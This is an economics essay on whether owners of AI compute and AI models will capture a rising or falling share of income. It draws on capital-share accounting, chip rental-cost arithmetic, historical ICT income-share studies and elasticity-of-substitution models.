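# Will owners of AI compute capture a rising or falling share of income?

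## What it means to capture a share of income

AI compute is the computing work of training and running AI models. Its income share is the percentage of total income that goes to the owners of the chips and data centers that do this work. Model owners, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, earn a separate stream of income by charging for the use of their models or selling products built on them. It is an open question whether these two streams will grow or shrink relative to everyone else's income as AI gets cheaper and more capable. Ordinary computers fell in price for decades, and their share of income stayed small. AI may turn out differently because it can do much more of the work that people now get paid for.

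### How total income divides

*Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie 2015) explains the basic division with a sawmill. The income the mill creates is its lumber sales minus the cost of the logs and taxes on production. Wages and benefits are labor income. Everything else is gross capital income, some of which goes to lenders as interest, some to the government as tax on profits, and the rest to shareholders or the mill's own reserves. Adding up the income created by every firm gives the economy's total income without double-counting inputs such as logs.

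To understand what owners of AI compute capture, we need to divide capital income into three parts. The first covers the value machines lose as they wear out or go out of date. The second is the ordinary return, which is what investors could have earned by putting the same money into something else of similar risk. The third is pure profit, which is what remains of a firm's revenue after it pays the ordinary cost of labor, materials and capital.

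A firm can earn pure profit by charging a markup, which is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of producing one more unit. But a high markup does not guarantee pure profit. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training an AI model, and each answer costs one cent to produce and sells for three cents, a markup of 3. If customers buy 50 billion answers, the company collects $1.5 billion and spends $500 million running the model. The remaining $1 billion only covers the cost of training, so investors get their money back but earn no return.

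Scarcity rent is the extra income an input earns because its supply cannot expand to meet demand. Land in a city center is the textbook example. Rivals cannot produce more of it to bring down the rent, whereas they can undercut a markup by offering the same product for less.

An input's share of income is its price times the quantity used, divided by total income. Suppose the price of a given amount of compute falls by 30% in a year. Buyers must then use about 43% more of it to keep total payments level, and about 47% more to keep the share level if total income has grown by 3%. If use grows by less than that, the share falls. The outcome therefore depends on how strongly buyers shift toward an input as it gets relatively cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

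Owners' share of income can also rise through higher prices alone. Rognlie found that in the seven largest advanced economies, capital income from housing grew from roughly 3% of net private-sector income in 1948 to 9% in 2010. He attributes much of this to scarcer land and more expensive construction. People ended up with less housing than they otherwise would have had, but rent per unit rose by more than enough to make up for the owners having less to rent out.

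### Who owns the layers of the AI supply chain

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides the businesses that supply AI into five layers: chips, data centers and cloud services, data tools, models, and applications. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme and estimates the worldwide revenue of each layer.

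| Layer | What it supplies | Some of the firms in it | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | $180 billion |
| Cloud AI infrastructure | Computing time in data centers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave | $27 billion |
| Tools | Software for building and managing AI systems | Hugging Face, Weights & Biases | $6.4 billion |
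| Models | Access for developers and businesses | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral | $20 billion |
| Applications | Chatbots, coding assistants, legal and medical products | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Harvey | $19 billion |

Chip makers take in far more than the others partly because of timing. They are paid when they sell the chips, while the buyers earn the money back over years. The biggest buyers also use many of their chips for their own products, and the cloud figure covers only the AI-related part of what cloud companies charge others. The numbers are also quickly becoming outdated. Anthropic alone took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $39 billion for all models and applications in the 2025 estimate.

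Chip makers supply the compute owners, and many of them do nothing else. Frost and colleagues name TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix as specialists that provide critical inputs without necessarily running clouds or building models. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks chip purchases, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of one standard Nvidia chip. Some of these companies also own models, and Alphabet, Google's parent, works in every layer. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly bought their compute from others, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they use.

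### Why revenue is not income

Anthropic's accounts show how much revenue can differ from income. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports expenses of $34.5 billion against revenue of $33.2 billion over those nine months, an operating loss of $1.26 billion. The largest expense by far was compute and infrastructure, which Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research page for investors, puts at $18.8 billion. That is about 57 cents per dollar of revenue. Most of it became revenue for other companies, which in turn had to pay for chips, buildings and electricity. Adding up the revenue of all five layers therefore counts the same dollar several times.

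Anthropic's models may earn income despite the loss. Part of the computing bill paid for training future models, which Bontadini and colleagues would class as investment, much like building a factory. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan 2026) reports that the company still made a 15% margin in that quarter, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges. But a split of income between labor and capital should include stock-based pay, because shares that a company gives its staff for their work are labor income, even if they make the staff rich.

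When a bank rents computing from a cloud company, official statisticians count the payment as the purchase of a service, so the capital income appears in the cloud company's industry rather than in banking. Bontadini and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle to measuring how far AI has spread. It matters much less for measuring owners' share of income, because the income is still recorded in the industry of the company that owns the machines.

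### What a year's use of a chip costs

Compute owners have to charge enough to cover three things, and economists call the total the rental cost:

rental cost = price × (required return + wear + expected yearly fall in price)

Suppose a chip costs $30,000, its buyer requires a 10% annual return, wear reduces its value by 10% a year, and the price of equivalent chips falls by 30% a year. The annual rental cost is the sum of these rates, 50% of $30,000, or $15,000. Of this, $3,000 covers wear, $9,000 covers the fall in price, and the remaining $3,000 is net return.

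A falling price makes a machine more expensive to use because the rent has to make up for the owner's loss in resale value. An owner who starts the year with a $30,000 chip and collects $15,000 in rent ends with a chip worth $18,000 and a total of $33,000, or 10% more than at the start. If the rent had covered only wear and the required return, it would have been $6,000, and the owner would have ended with $24,000, or 20% less than at the start.

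Even specialists can get the sign on that last term wrong. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* gives the standard condition: taxes aside, a machine's rent plus any change in its price must equal the return and wear on the machine. A fall in price is a negative change, so the rent must be higher to make up for it. The main equation in the April 2026 draft by Bontadini and colleagues instead subtracts the rate of price decline, though their footnote has the correct sign. With the printed sign, the chip in the example would rent for minus $3,000.

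Falling prices are also the main cost in practice, at least for personal computers. In *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, Geske, Ramey and Shapiro used resale prices to separate the causes of a used computer's loss in value. Most of the loss came from the falling cost of replacing it. Once they had accounted for obsolescence, deterioration with age was negligible. AI chips run much harder than desktop computers, so the example's 10% for wear may well be more accurate for them, but that is a guess.

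If compute earned 10% of all income, in the proportions of this example, eight of those ten points would only offset the machines' loss of value. The owners' net share would be the other two points out of the 92 that remain after subtracting that loss, or about 2.2%. Rognlie makes the same observation about short-lived software. An industry that runs on it can have a high gross capital share and a low net one, with most of the proceeds going to the engineers who keep rewriting the software. Much of the money spent on replacing AI chips would go to Nvidia and its suppliers.

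The right measure depends on the purpose. The gross share is closer to what matters to a worker whose job a machine has taken, while the net share better shows who ends up with money to spend or save, and so who grows rich.

Net income is also volatile because it is the small amount left after much larger costs. If a shortage lets the owner of the $30,000 chip charge $25,000 for the year instead of $15,000, the extra $10,000 is scarcity rent, and the net return rises from $3,000 to $13,000. A two-thirds increase in the rental price therefore more than quadruples the net return. If the price instead falls by a fifth, from $15,000 to $12,000, the net return is zero.

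### Four claims that sound alike

A prediction that the owners of compute will "capture" the gains from AI might mean that compute's share of income will rise, that its owners' net share will rise, that the people and firms who own compute today will gain, or that ownership will become more concentrated. Each of these can happen without the next, though people often treat them as the same prediction.

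Compute's share of income can rise while the net share of its owners as a group falls. Suppose compute earns 2% of total income and chip prices fall by 10% a year. If the annual rental cost covers a 10% return, 10% wear and the 10% price decline, a third of it is net return, or about 0.67% of income. Then progress speeds up, chip prices start falling by 30% a year, and buyers use so much more compute that it earns 3% of income. Net return is now a fifth of the rental cost, or 0.6% of income, slightly less than before.

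Compute owners as a group can capture a rising net share while the people who own compute today lose out. Suppose today's owners bought chips expecting prices to fall by 30%, and prices fall by 40%. In the example above, the additional $3,000 of lost value wipes out the year's net return. New buyers then get better chips for less money and may earn high returns. Investors worried about something similar in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) cites a Reuters report that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, three companies that rent out AI computing, had fallen by more than 30% that month. Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of the year had been nearly four times that of a year earlier. Share prices reflect expectations, so the fall does not show whether net shares are rising or falling, but it does show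 that a boom in spending on compute does not protect those who already own it.

Today's owners can also gain while ownership spreads. Among model developers, Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public is an example. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, the company proposed to issue about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. MarketWatch put the valuation it was seeking at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, compared with $965 billion at its May funding round, according to Sacra. A sale on those terms would give the May investors large unrealized gains and add many new part-owners.

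Ownership of AI compute can become more concentrated whatever happens to the owners' income. The five companies that Epoch AI tracks increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% to 71% between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but that share is based on a count of chips and would be the same if the chips had earned nothing. Control can also come without a right to income. Anthropic's founders are to hold, through their own company, a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, and a trust with no financial stake will generally choose the majority of the board. Neither the special share nor the trust's stock carries any right to Anthropic's profits.

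## The income share of computers and software since the 1950s

The computing power on a desk today is about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Over the same period, the share of US income going to computers, software and related equipment stayed in the low single digits.

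Some studies report a large rise in the income share of computers and software, and others report a fall. Their results differ mostly because they cover different years and different assets.

### The rise from 1950 to 2013

Eden and Gaggl (2017), in *On the Welfare Implications of Automation*, estimated that information and communications technology (ICT) earned 0.63% of US income in 1950, 1.20% in 1967 and 4.10% in 2013. The share grew about 6.5-fold because the stock of ICT expanded faster than its rental price fell.

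Nobody can observe these figures directly, because a company that uses its own computers pays no rent for them. Economists have to estimate what that rent would have been. Eden and Gaggl start with total capital income and divide it among types of capital, using US Bureau of Economic Analysis data on each type's value, depreciation rate and price changes. Their key assumption is that every type earns the same return after accounting for its loss in value.

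Suppose an economy has $100 of ICT, which loses 30% of its value each year, and $900 of other capital, which loses 5%. The owners receive $155 a year. Replacing the lost value takes $30 for ICT and $45 for the other capital, which leaves $80, or an 8% return on the full $1,000. The method therefore attributes $38 to ICT, which is $30 for lost value plus an $8 return. That is about a quarter of all capital income, even though ICT is only a tenth of the capital.

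This method cannot show whether owners of ICT earned more than other investors, because it assumes that they did not. If a software company makes large profits from its market position, the method spreads them over every office building and truck in the country. This spreading also limits how much pure profit can distort the estimate for ICT. Labor's share of income fell by 6.5 percentage points between 1950 and 2013, and ICT made up about 13% of nonresidential capital toward the end of that period. Even if the entire 6.5 points had become pure profit, the method would have credited ICT with less than one point of it, compared with the measured increase of 3.5 points.

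The definition of ICT matters more. Eden and Gaggl count communications equipment, medical and other instruments, photocopiers, and research by chip and electronics makers, as well as some household devices such as home computers and telephones. The asset values in their appendix imply the following breakdown of business ICT for 2000 to 2013:

| Type of asset | Part of the value of business ICT |
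|---|---|
| Software | 30% |
| Communications equipment | 27% |
| Medical and other instruments | 21% |
| Computers, storage, printers and terminals | 11% |
| Electronics and software research, photocopiers, office machines | 12% |

Eden and Gaggl acknowledge that some of the instruments are probably not ICT, and say that their results do not depend on them. But the fourth row, which is the relevant precedent for AI chips, is small. If computers were about a ninth of ICT capital, they probably earned roughly 0.5% to 1% of US income, well below 4.1%. The higher figure allows for computers losing value faster than most other equipment.

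The 4.1% is also a gross share, measured before depreciation. Eden and Gaggl's model uses an ICT depreciation rate of about 21% a year at the end of the period and implies an ordinary return of 2.7%. At those rates, the net return is about an eighth of what ICT earns, or roughly half a percent of total income. Doubling the return to 5.4% would still give owners less than 1% of total income.

### How much of labor's loss went to ICT

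Labor's share of income fell from 63.6% to 57.1% over the period. In an accounting sense, ICT gained 3.5 of those 6.5 points, or about half, and other capital gained the remaining 3.0. Eden and Gaggl trace the growth in other capital's share after 2001 entirely to buildings and housing, in line with Rognlie's findings.

Whether cheaper ICT caused that half is harder to establish. Eden and Gaggl simulated an economy in which the price of ICT relative to other goods falls by about 85%, as it did in the official data, and ICT depreciates faster over time. Labor's share in the simulation falls by 3.46 percentage points, almost exactly as much as ICT's share actually rose. But they chose the model's settings to fit the trends in ICT's income relative to labor's, so the match is weak evidence that the model is right.

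They also tried versions in which demand for routine work, such as clerical and production jobs, falls partly for reasons unrelated to the price of ICT. In these versions, cheaper ICT explains 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points of the fall in labor's share, or 31% to 40% of it. I would therefore treat "about half" as the upper end of what their work supports.

Most of the share of income that routine workers lost went to other workers. In the main simulation, the share of income paid for routine jobs falls by 13.4 percentage points between 1967 and 2013. Non-routine jobs, such as management, professional work and personal services, gain 10.5 of those points, and ICT gains 2.9.

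In the simulation, workers' income rises even though their share falls. Total output grows by about 14% by the end, or $14 for every $100 produced at the start. About $4 of that goes to owners of ICT, about $5 to workers and about $5 to owners of other capital. Owners of ICT receive less than a third of the gains from cheaper ICT, and they have to spend most of what they receive on replacing their machines.

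### The peak around 2000

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) presents a series starting in the 1980s that looks much less favorable to owners. The share of value added going to "IT" peaks near 4.5% around 2000 and then falls to about 3%. Jones argues that computers spread everywhere but their prices fell even faster. The chart is labeled only "IT" and lists no assets or data source, so its levels are not directly comparable with Eden and Gaggl's.

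Jones said in *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, that payments to computers rose from about 2.5% to 3.1% of GDP in the 1990s and have since fallen to about 2%. A chart in his *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025) covers a similar range, and its series is credited to joint work with Chris Tonetti.

A change of denominator may explain much of the gap. The business sector produces roughly three-quarters of US GDP, so 3.1% of GDP is about 4.1% of business value added. The 2025 peak would still be lower than the 2026 one, and the remaining difference could come from revised data or a longer list of assets. Jones also puts software alone at 2% of GDP, the same share he gave for computers as a whole in his 2025 talk, which also suggests that his definitions differ.

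The levels are therefore uncertain, but both estimates show the share falling by about a third from its peak, from 3.1% to 2% in one and from 4.5% to 3% in the other. If AI compute followed the same path, its owners' share of income would rise during the building boom and then lose a good part of that increase, even as AI use kept growing.

None of these series measures the income of companies that make computers. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* puts the IT-producing industries at less than 5% of gross domestic income in the 1990s. That figure includes the wages of people who design and build computers, but excludes what the computers earn for the banks and shops that buy them. Similarly, adding up the income of Nvidia and its suppliers today would not measure what compute owners earn from the chips.

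### The rise in software since 2017

More recent data show the income share rising again, at least for software. Bontadini and colleagues combine official US productivity statistics for 1987 to 2024 with surveys of business research spending. They find that the income share of software, including research on software and AI, began to climb steeply in 2017.

Including research matters for AI because a series limited to computers and finished software products would miss a large part of what model owners are building. The research measure covers the computing, data and energy used in the work, so much of the cost of developing an AI model would count as investment in software.

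Most of the increase occurred in the industries that produce software, which make up only about 6% of the nonfarm economy. For these industries alone to raise the national share by one point, software's share of their income would have to rise by about 17 points. In the rest of the economy, Bontadini and colleagues find only a modest increase, partly from software research by manufacturers and specialist research firms.

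The earlier rise was much broader. Eden and Gaggl found that ICT's income share grew by about 3.9% a year across 19 sectors from 1949 to 2012. The estimate was the same after they controlled for lasting differences between sectors, so the growth did not come only from ICT-heavy industries becoming a larger part of the economy.

The post-2017 increase may not reflect a growing reward for owning software, for at least two reasons. First, software that a company writes for itself has no sale price, so statisticians value it largely by what it cost to produce. A hiring boom at software companies can therefore add to measured software capital before the software has earned anything. Second, a calculation that divides an industry's profits among its assets will assign most of a software company's profits to software, whether they come from useful code or from a lack of competitors.

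### How the findings fit together

| Study | Years | Assets | How income is assigned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eden and Gaggl | 1950–2013 | Computers, software, communications equipment, instruments, office machines, electronics research, household devices | Same net return on every type of capital | Rise from 0.63% to 4.10% of income |
| Jones, 2025 talk | 1990s to 2025 | "Computers" | Not given | 2.5% to 3.1% of GDP, then down to 2% |
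| Jones, 2026 chart | 1980s to 2020s | "IT" | Not given | Peak near 4.5% of value added, then about 3% |
| Bontadini and colleagues | 1987–2024 | Software and software research, with ICT equipment shown separately | Rental income based on official productivity data | Steep rise in software's share from 2017 |

The long rise and the later decline are compatible because they cover different periods. A share that rose from under 1% in 1950 to a peak around 2000 could then fall by a third and still be several times its 1950 level. Comparing only 1950 with 2013 would not show any peak in between.

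Software's share of income could rise while the share of IT as a whole fell because IT also includes hardware, such as communications equipment and printers. Eden and Gaggl's appendix shows a similar split already happening between 2000 and 2013. As a share of nonresidential capital, communications equipment shrank by 2.6% a year and printers by almost 10% a year, while custom software and software that companies wrote for themselves grew by 2% to 3% a year. These are shares of the value of capital rather than of income, but the two usually move together unless depreciation or price trends change a lot.

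Differences in method affect the size of the trend but are probably less important for its direction. Evidence from outside the US also gives some support to the general level of the share. Bontadini and colleagues' estimates for nine industries in twelve countries, including the US, imply that ICT accounted for about 4% of costs. Their sample covers 1998 to 2007 and 2011 to 2019, and leaves out the information and communications industry, which contains most software producers.

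It is unresolved whether the recent rise in software's share is large enough to reverse the decline in Jones's series. The answer depends largely on whether the total should include software research. It clearly should when predicting the income of model owners, since a trained model is much more like software than like a computer. The history of hardware, which is less encouraging for owners, is a better guide to the income of compute owners.

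### What renting from the cloud does to the figures

Some of the concentration in the software industry comes from the way statisticians record cloud computing. Suppose a bank creates $100 million of income, pays $60 million to its staff and keeps $40 million as capital income, $10 million of which comes from its own servers. It then sells the servers to a cloud company and rents the same computing for $10 million a year.

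The bank's recorded income falls to $90 million because it now buys its computing as a service. Labor's share at the bank rises from 60% to 67%, although its labor income is still $60 million, and the bank appears to earn nothing from computers. If we ignore the cloud company's own staff and electricity, its capital income rises by $10 million. Together, the bank and the cloud company still have $60 million of labor income and $40 million of capital income, so the national shares don't change.

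Bontadini and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding cloud payments back to the industries that pay them. This makes the share of digital capital outside the software industry look noticeably higher and narrows the gap between producers and users. The correction covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI, because the data do not separate the two. It also describes where businesses use computing, not who gets paid for it. Adding the corrected figure for users to the uncorrected one for producers would count the same income twice.

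Capital's share of national income can change if the cloud company has market power. Suppose it charges $14 million for the same computing and the bank passes the extra $4 million on to its customers. Total income becomes $104 million and capital income $44 million, so capital's share rises from 40% to just over 42%. If the bank cannot pass the cost on, capital's share stays at 40% and the $4 million moves from the bank's owners to the cloud company's.

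Bontadini and colleagues treat the first case as a possible upward bias, since recorded capital income has grown without any increase in the capital that businesses use. This is correct for measuring how much computers contribute to production. But the $4 million is real income that goes to the cloud company's owners, so a study of who captures the gains from AI should count it, as pure profit or scarcity rent rather than as the ordinary return on a server.

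Rented computing can also make the national capital share look too low. If a company spends $10 million on cloud services to build a model, the accounts may treat that investment as a running cost. Recording it as investment would raise the company's income and the nation's by $10 million that year, all of it capital income. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) notes that the US began counting business software as investment only in 1999, and that its national accounts still have no separate line for AI.

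When a French bank rents computing from an American company, the payment reduces recorded income in France and raises it in the United States, even if the American company earns only an ordinary return. Cloud companies move work between data centers, so statisticians often cannot tell where the computing physically took place. Official guidance from 2025 recommends following the payments instead.

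The 2025 revision of international accounting rules will move some of this capital back to its users. A company with a long-term contract for dedicated cloud hardware will count as investing in that hardware if it bears the risk of operating it. Pay-as-you-go computing and most access to AI models will still count as purchases of a service. As countries adopt the rules, recorded capital could jump at AI developers with large dedicated contracts and drop at their cloud suppliers, without any change in who owns the chips.

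## Why a cheaper input can earn a smaller share

In Jones's series, computers' share of income rose until about 2000 because growth in their use more than offset their falling prices. The share has fallen since, because growth in use no longer makes up for the price declines. A simple formula links the elasticity of substitution to changes in income shares.

### From prices to income shares

Suppose there are only two inputs, compute and everything else, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to everything else, its relative use rises by about 0.5%. These increases compound, so if compute becomes ten times cheaper, its relative use grows by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. Each unit's relative price is a tenth of what it was, so relative spending on compute falls to about 32% of its earlier level.

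In general:

new ratio of income shares = old ratio × (number of times cheaper)^(elasticity − 1)

The ratio is compute's share divided by the share of everything else, and the "minus 1" reflects the lower price of each unit. If compute starts with 4% of income, the ratio is 4 to 96, and a tenfold fall in its relative price has the following effects:

| Elasticity | Growth in relative use of compute | Compute's share afterwards |
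|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 1.3% |
| 1 | 10 times | 4% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 11.6% |

If the relative price fell by 30% a year, a tenfold drop would take about six and a half years. The ratio of shares would shrink by about 16% a year at an elasticity of 0.5 and grow by about 20% a year at 1.5.

The price in this formula is the rental cost. It falls as fast as chip prices only if the required return, the rate of wear and the expected rate of price decline stay the same.

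A smaller share can still mean a larger income. In the first row of the table, compute owners would earn more than before if total income more than tripled while compute got cheaper.

### Weak links

The elasticity can be below 1 even for a technology that readily replaces people. Jones points out that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrices to invert. Faster computers don't help with that decision, so there is a limit to how much more a company will spend on them.

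Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this into a model of the whole economy. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so companies give the task to whichever does it more cheaply. The tasks themselves are complements, meaning that more of one cannot easily make up for a lack of another. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5. If all tasks are equally important, the model then reduces to:

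1 ÷ total output = 1 ÷ (output of task 1) + 1 ÷ (output of task 2) + …

Suppose a law firm uses software to draft contracts and people to negotiate them. With 200 units of each task, the firm's output is 100, and each task earns half of the income. Then the software improves and produces 2,000 units of drafting. Output rises to only 182, and even unlimited drafting would not raise it above 200.

As the software improves, its share of income falls from 50% to 9%. Its owners' income drops from 50 to about 17, while the income of the negotiators, who do the task software cannot do, rises from 50 to about 165.

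Jones and Tonetti use the same reasoning to ask what would happen if every task that software now does became free and unlimited. The result depends on software's current share of GDP, which they put at about 2%:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 ÷ (1 − share))^(elasticity ÷ (1 − elasticity))

At an elasticity of 0.5, GDP rises by about 2%. The gain is 0.7% at an elasticity of 0.25 and 6% at 0.75. If GDP starts at $100 and the elasticity is 0.5, software suppliers' income falls from $2 to zero, and everyone else's rises from $98 to $102. Users gain $4, twice the rise in GDP, because they also keep the $2 they used to pay for software.

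GDP gains are larger, and depend much more on the elasticity, when the tasks that become free earned more to begin with. Jones and Tonetti repeat the calculation for tasks that earn half of all labor income, or about a third of GDP, as a rough stand-in for office work. GDP then rises by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 238% at 0.75, and in both cases the free tasks end up earning nothing.

These calculations assume that the list of tasks that become free stays fixed. They are a good guide to what happens when a technology gets better at what it already does, but much of the interest in AI comes from the possibility that it will do new things.

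### The race between better machines and wider automation

When machines take over a task, their owners receive the income that workers used to earn from it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, companies normally make the switch when machines and people cost the same, so if workers earned 1% of total income for the task, machine owners at first earn about 1%. As the machines continue to improve, the task gets cheaper and its share of total income shrinks. Owners as a group can therefore maintain their share only if machines keep taking over new tasks.

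The economists Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu built a model of this race, which Charles Jones simplifies to:

capital's share = fraction of tasks automated ÷ productivity of machines

Suppose machines do 40% of tasks and their productivity is 1, and capital earns 40% of income. If automation spreads to 80% of tasks while machine productivity doubles, capital's share stays at 40%. After that, the fraction of tasks automated can rise only to 100%, but productivity can keep doubling. With nearly all tasks automated, capital would earn about 10% of income at a productivity of 10 and about 1% at a productivity of 100. Capital's share falls this way only while some tasks still require people, because capital would earn all the income in an economy that needed no labor.

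The history of US business fits the idea of a race. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Capital's share of income in those years was 35%, 33% and 42%. An older model by Joseph Zeira assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which makes capital's share equal to the fraction of tasks automated, however good the machines are. In that model, capital's share would have more than doubled between 1950 and 2000.

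Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 without taking over any more tasks, capital would have earned at most 0.4% of private business income in 2023, instead of 42%.

That number is fragile because it depends on when machines took over each task, which Jones and Tonetti estimated using ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they describe as "heroic". In their January 2026 draft, machines in private business improve at least 6.2 percentage points a year faster than people do. If automation has spread only half as fast as the tool's estimates imply, the minimum gap is 1.2 points. In the March draft, Jones and Tonetti lower their minimum across industries from about 5 points to 3. Slower improvement would have reduced capital's share less, so 0.4% is probably too low. But capital's share would still have fallen as long as machines improved faster than people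 and the elasticity was below 1.

Compute owners could keep their share if AI took over enough new work. In the first example, a tenfold fall in price at an elasticity of 0.5 cut compute's share from 4% to 1.3% of total income. AI could make up the missing 2.7 points by taking over tasks that now earn workers 2.7% of total income. That is less than a twentieth of all US labor income, which seems a small amount for a technology that can already do much of a programmer's job.

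As compute's share of income grows, AI has to take over more work to offset a given fall in price. If compute earned 30% of income, the same price fall would reduce its share to 12%, and AI would have to take over tasks worth 18% of total income to make up the difference. Compute's share could therefore rise quickly while it is small and fall later, even if the elasticity never changed.

AI may also take over tasks more suddenly than in the model. Suppose workers earn 5% of total income for a task, and a new AI system can suddenly do it for a tenth of the cost. If competition pushes the price down to that cost, the task's share falls to about 1.6% at an elasticity of 0.5. The workers lose 5% of total income, but AI's owners gain less than a third of that. They could keep more only if competition were weak enough for them to charge almost as much as the workers did.

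### Estimates from past technology

Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.5 partly on studies of capital and labor as a whole, including recent estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks should be no higher than the elasticity between capital and labor, because companies also give machines new tasks when machines get cheaper. This makes capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

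This is weak evidence about AI, because most capital consists of things like buildings and vehicles. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues that economy-wide estimates combine too many types of capital to show how easily AI can replace workers in a particular company or industry.

Bontadini and colleagues come closer by estimating elasticities for software and ICT separately. They average data for nine industries in 12 countries over 1998–2007 and over 2011–2019, to smooth out slow adjustments and avoid the financial crisis and the pandemic. They then compare changes in each input's share of costs with changes in its price relative to wages, allowing for a steady drift in shares unrelated to prices.

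They leave out mining, energy and construction because land is an important but unmeasured input in those industries. They also leave out information and communications, partly because software companies may substitute between inputs differently from other companies.

With only two inputs at a time, the elasticity of substitution is 0.54 between capital and labor, 0.82 between ICT and all other inputs, and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. If the ICT elasticity applied to compute, a tenfold fall in the price of compute would reduce its share from 4% to 2.7%. With the software elasticity, the share would fall to 1.0%.

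Bontadini and colleagues also estimate a version with four inputs: ICT, other physical capital, other intangibles (such as research and organizational know-how) and labor. When one price changes, companies adjust their use of all four, so this version uses the Morishima elasticity, which measures how the relative use of two inputs changes after those adjustments. Every estimate is below 1, ranging from 0.38 to 0.89. For a change in the price of ICT, the elasticity between ICT and labor is 0.59, so a 10% price fall lowers ICT's share relative to labor's by about 4%.

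They then simulate 40 years of price changes, starting from the average shares in 2011–2019:

| Scenario | ICT price per year | Price of other intangibles per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trends continue | −0.6% | +1.9% | Labor's share falls slightly and ICT's is roughly flat |
| ICT gets cheaper faster | −10% | +1.9% | ICT's share reaches zero within 30 years and labor's rises |
| Both get cheaper | −20% | −10% | Both inputs' shares fall and labor's rises further |

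The disappearance of ICT's share should not be taken literally. In the estimated equation, each 10% fall in price takes about the same number of percentage points off ICT's share, however small that share has become. Once ICT is below roughly 1.6% of costs, the equation implies that companies would use less of it as it got cheaper. With a constant elasticity below 1, the share would keep shrinking but never reach zero. The simulations also assume that prices fall more than ten times as fast as they did in the 2011–2019 data.

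The estimates may be too low for three reasons. Companies' ICT costs leave out their payments for cloud computing, which Bontadini and colleagues expect to bias the elasticity downward. Companies also need time to reorganize around a new technology, so their response over a few years understates their eventual response. Finally, the excluded information industry may be where software replaces labor most easily. Correcting these problems could plausibly raise the ICT estimate from 0.82 to above 1, but the software estimate of 0.39 would have to be much further off to exceed 1. The tables give no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how precise either estimate is.

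### Evidence that ICT replaces labor more easily

*Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* (Eden and Gaggl, 2019) reaches the opposite conclusion about ICT. It puts the elasticity of substitution between ICT and labor at about 1.3. At that elasticity, a tenfold fall in the price of compute would raise compute's share of income from 4% to about 8%.

Eden and Gaggl start from a 2014 finding by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman that labor's share of income fell more in countries where the price of investment goods fell faster. Karabarbounis and Neiman concluded that capital in general replaces labor easily. Eden and Gaggl object that only information and communication technology (ICT) had become cheaper, not capital in general. The rental cost of ICT in the US had fallen by almost 80% relative to wages since 1975. ICT made up only about 5% of the value of US capital but more than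 15% of investment, because companies have to replace it often.

Eden and Gaggl build a model that first combines ICT with labor, then combines the result with other capital. They choose the elasticity between ICT and labor so that the model reproduces the link between investment prices and labor's share across countries. In this model, cheaper ICT explains 1.1 points of the 2.6-point fall in labor's share in the US between 1992 and 2012. For a weighted average of countries, it explains 1.1 of 3.4 points.

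These results hardly change when Eden and Gaggl vary the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital as a whole from 0.6 to 1.3. ICT is such a small part of capital that it can replace labor easily even if most capital cannot. Low estimates of this elasticity for capital as a whole therefore do not rule out a high elasticity for compute.

But the evidence for an elasticity of 1.3 is weak. When Eden and Gaggl separate the effect of ICT prices from that of other capital prices across 41 countries, the estimated ICT effect is about as large as its standard error, so the data are also consistent with no effect. In their framework, no effect would mean an elasticity of about 1. The underlying data are also based on the assumption that ICT prices fell equally everywhere, so the differences between countries come from how much they invested in ICT. Countries that invested heavily in ICT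 may have lost labor income for other reasons, such as moving factory work abroad.

The two sets of estimates also measure somewhat different things. Bontadini and colleagues allow for a steady drift in shares unrelated to prices, which can account for part of the spread of computers into new tasks. Eden and Gaggl do not, so in their model this spread counts as an effect of falling prices.

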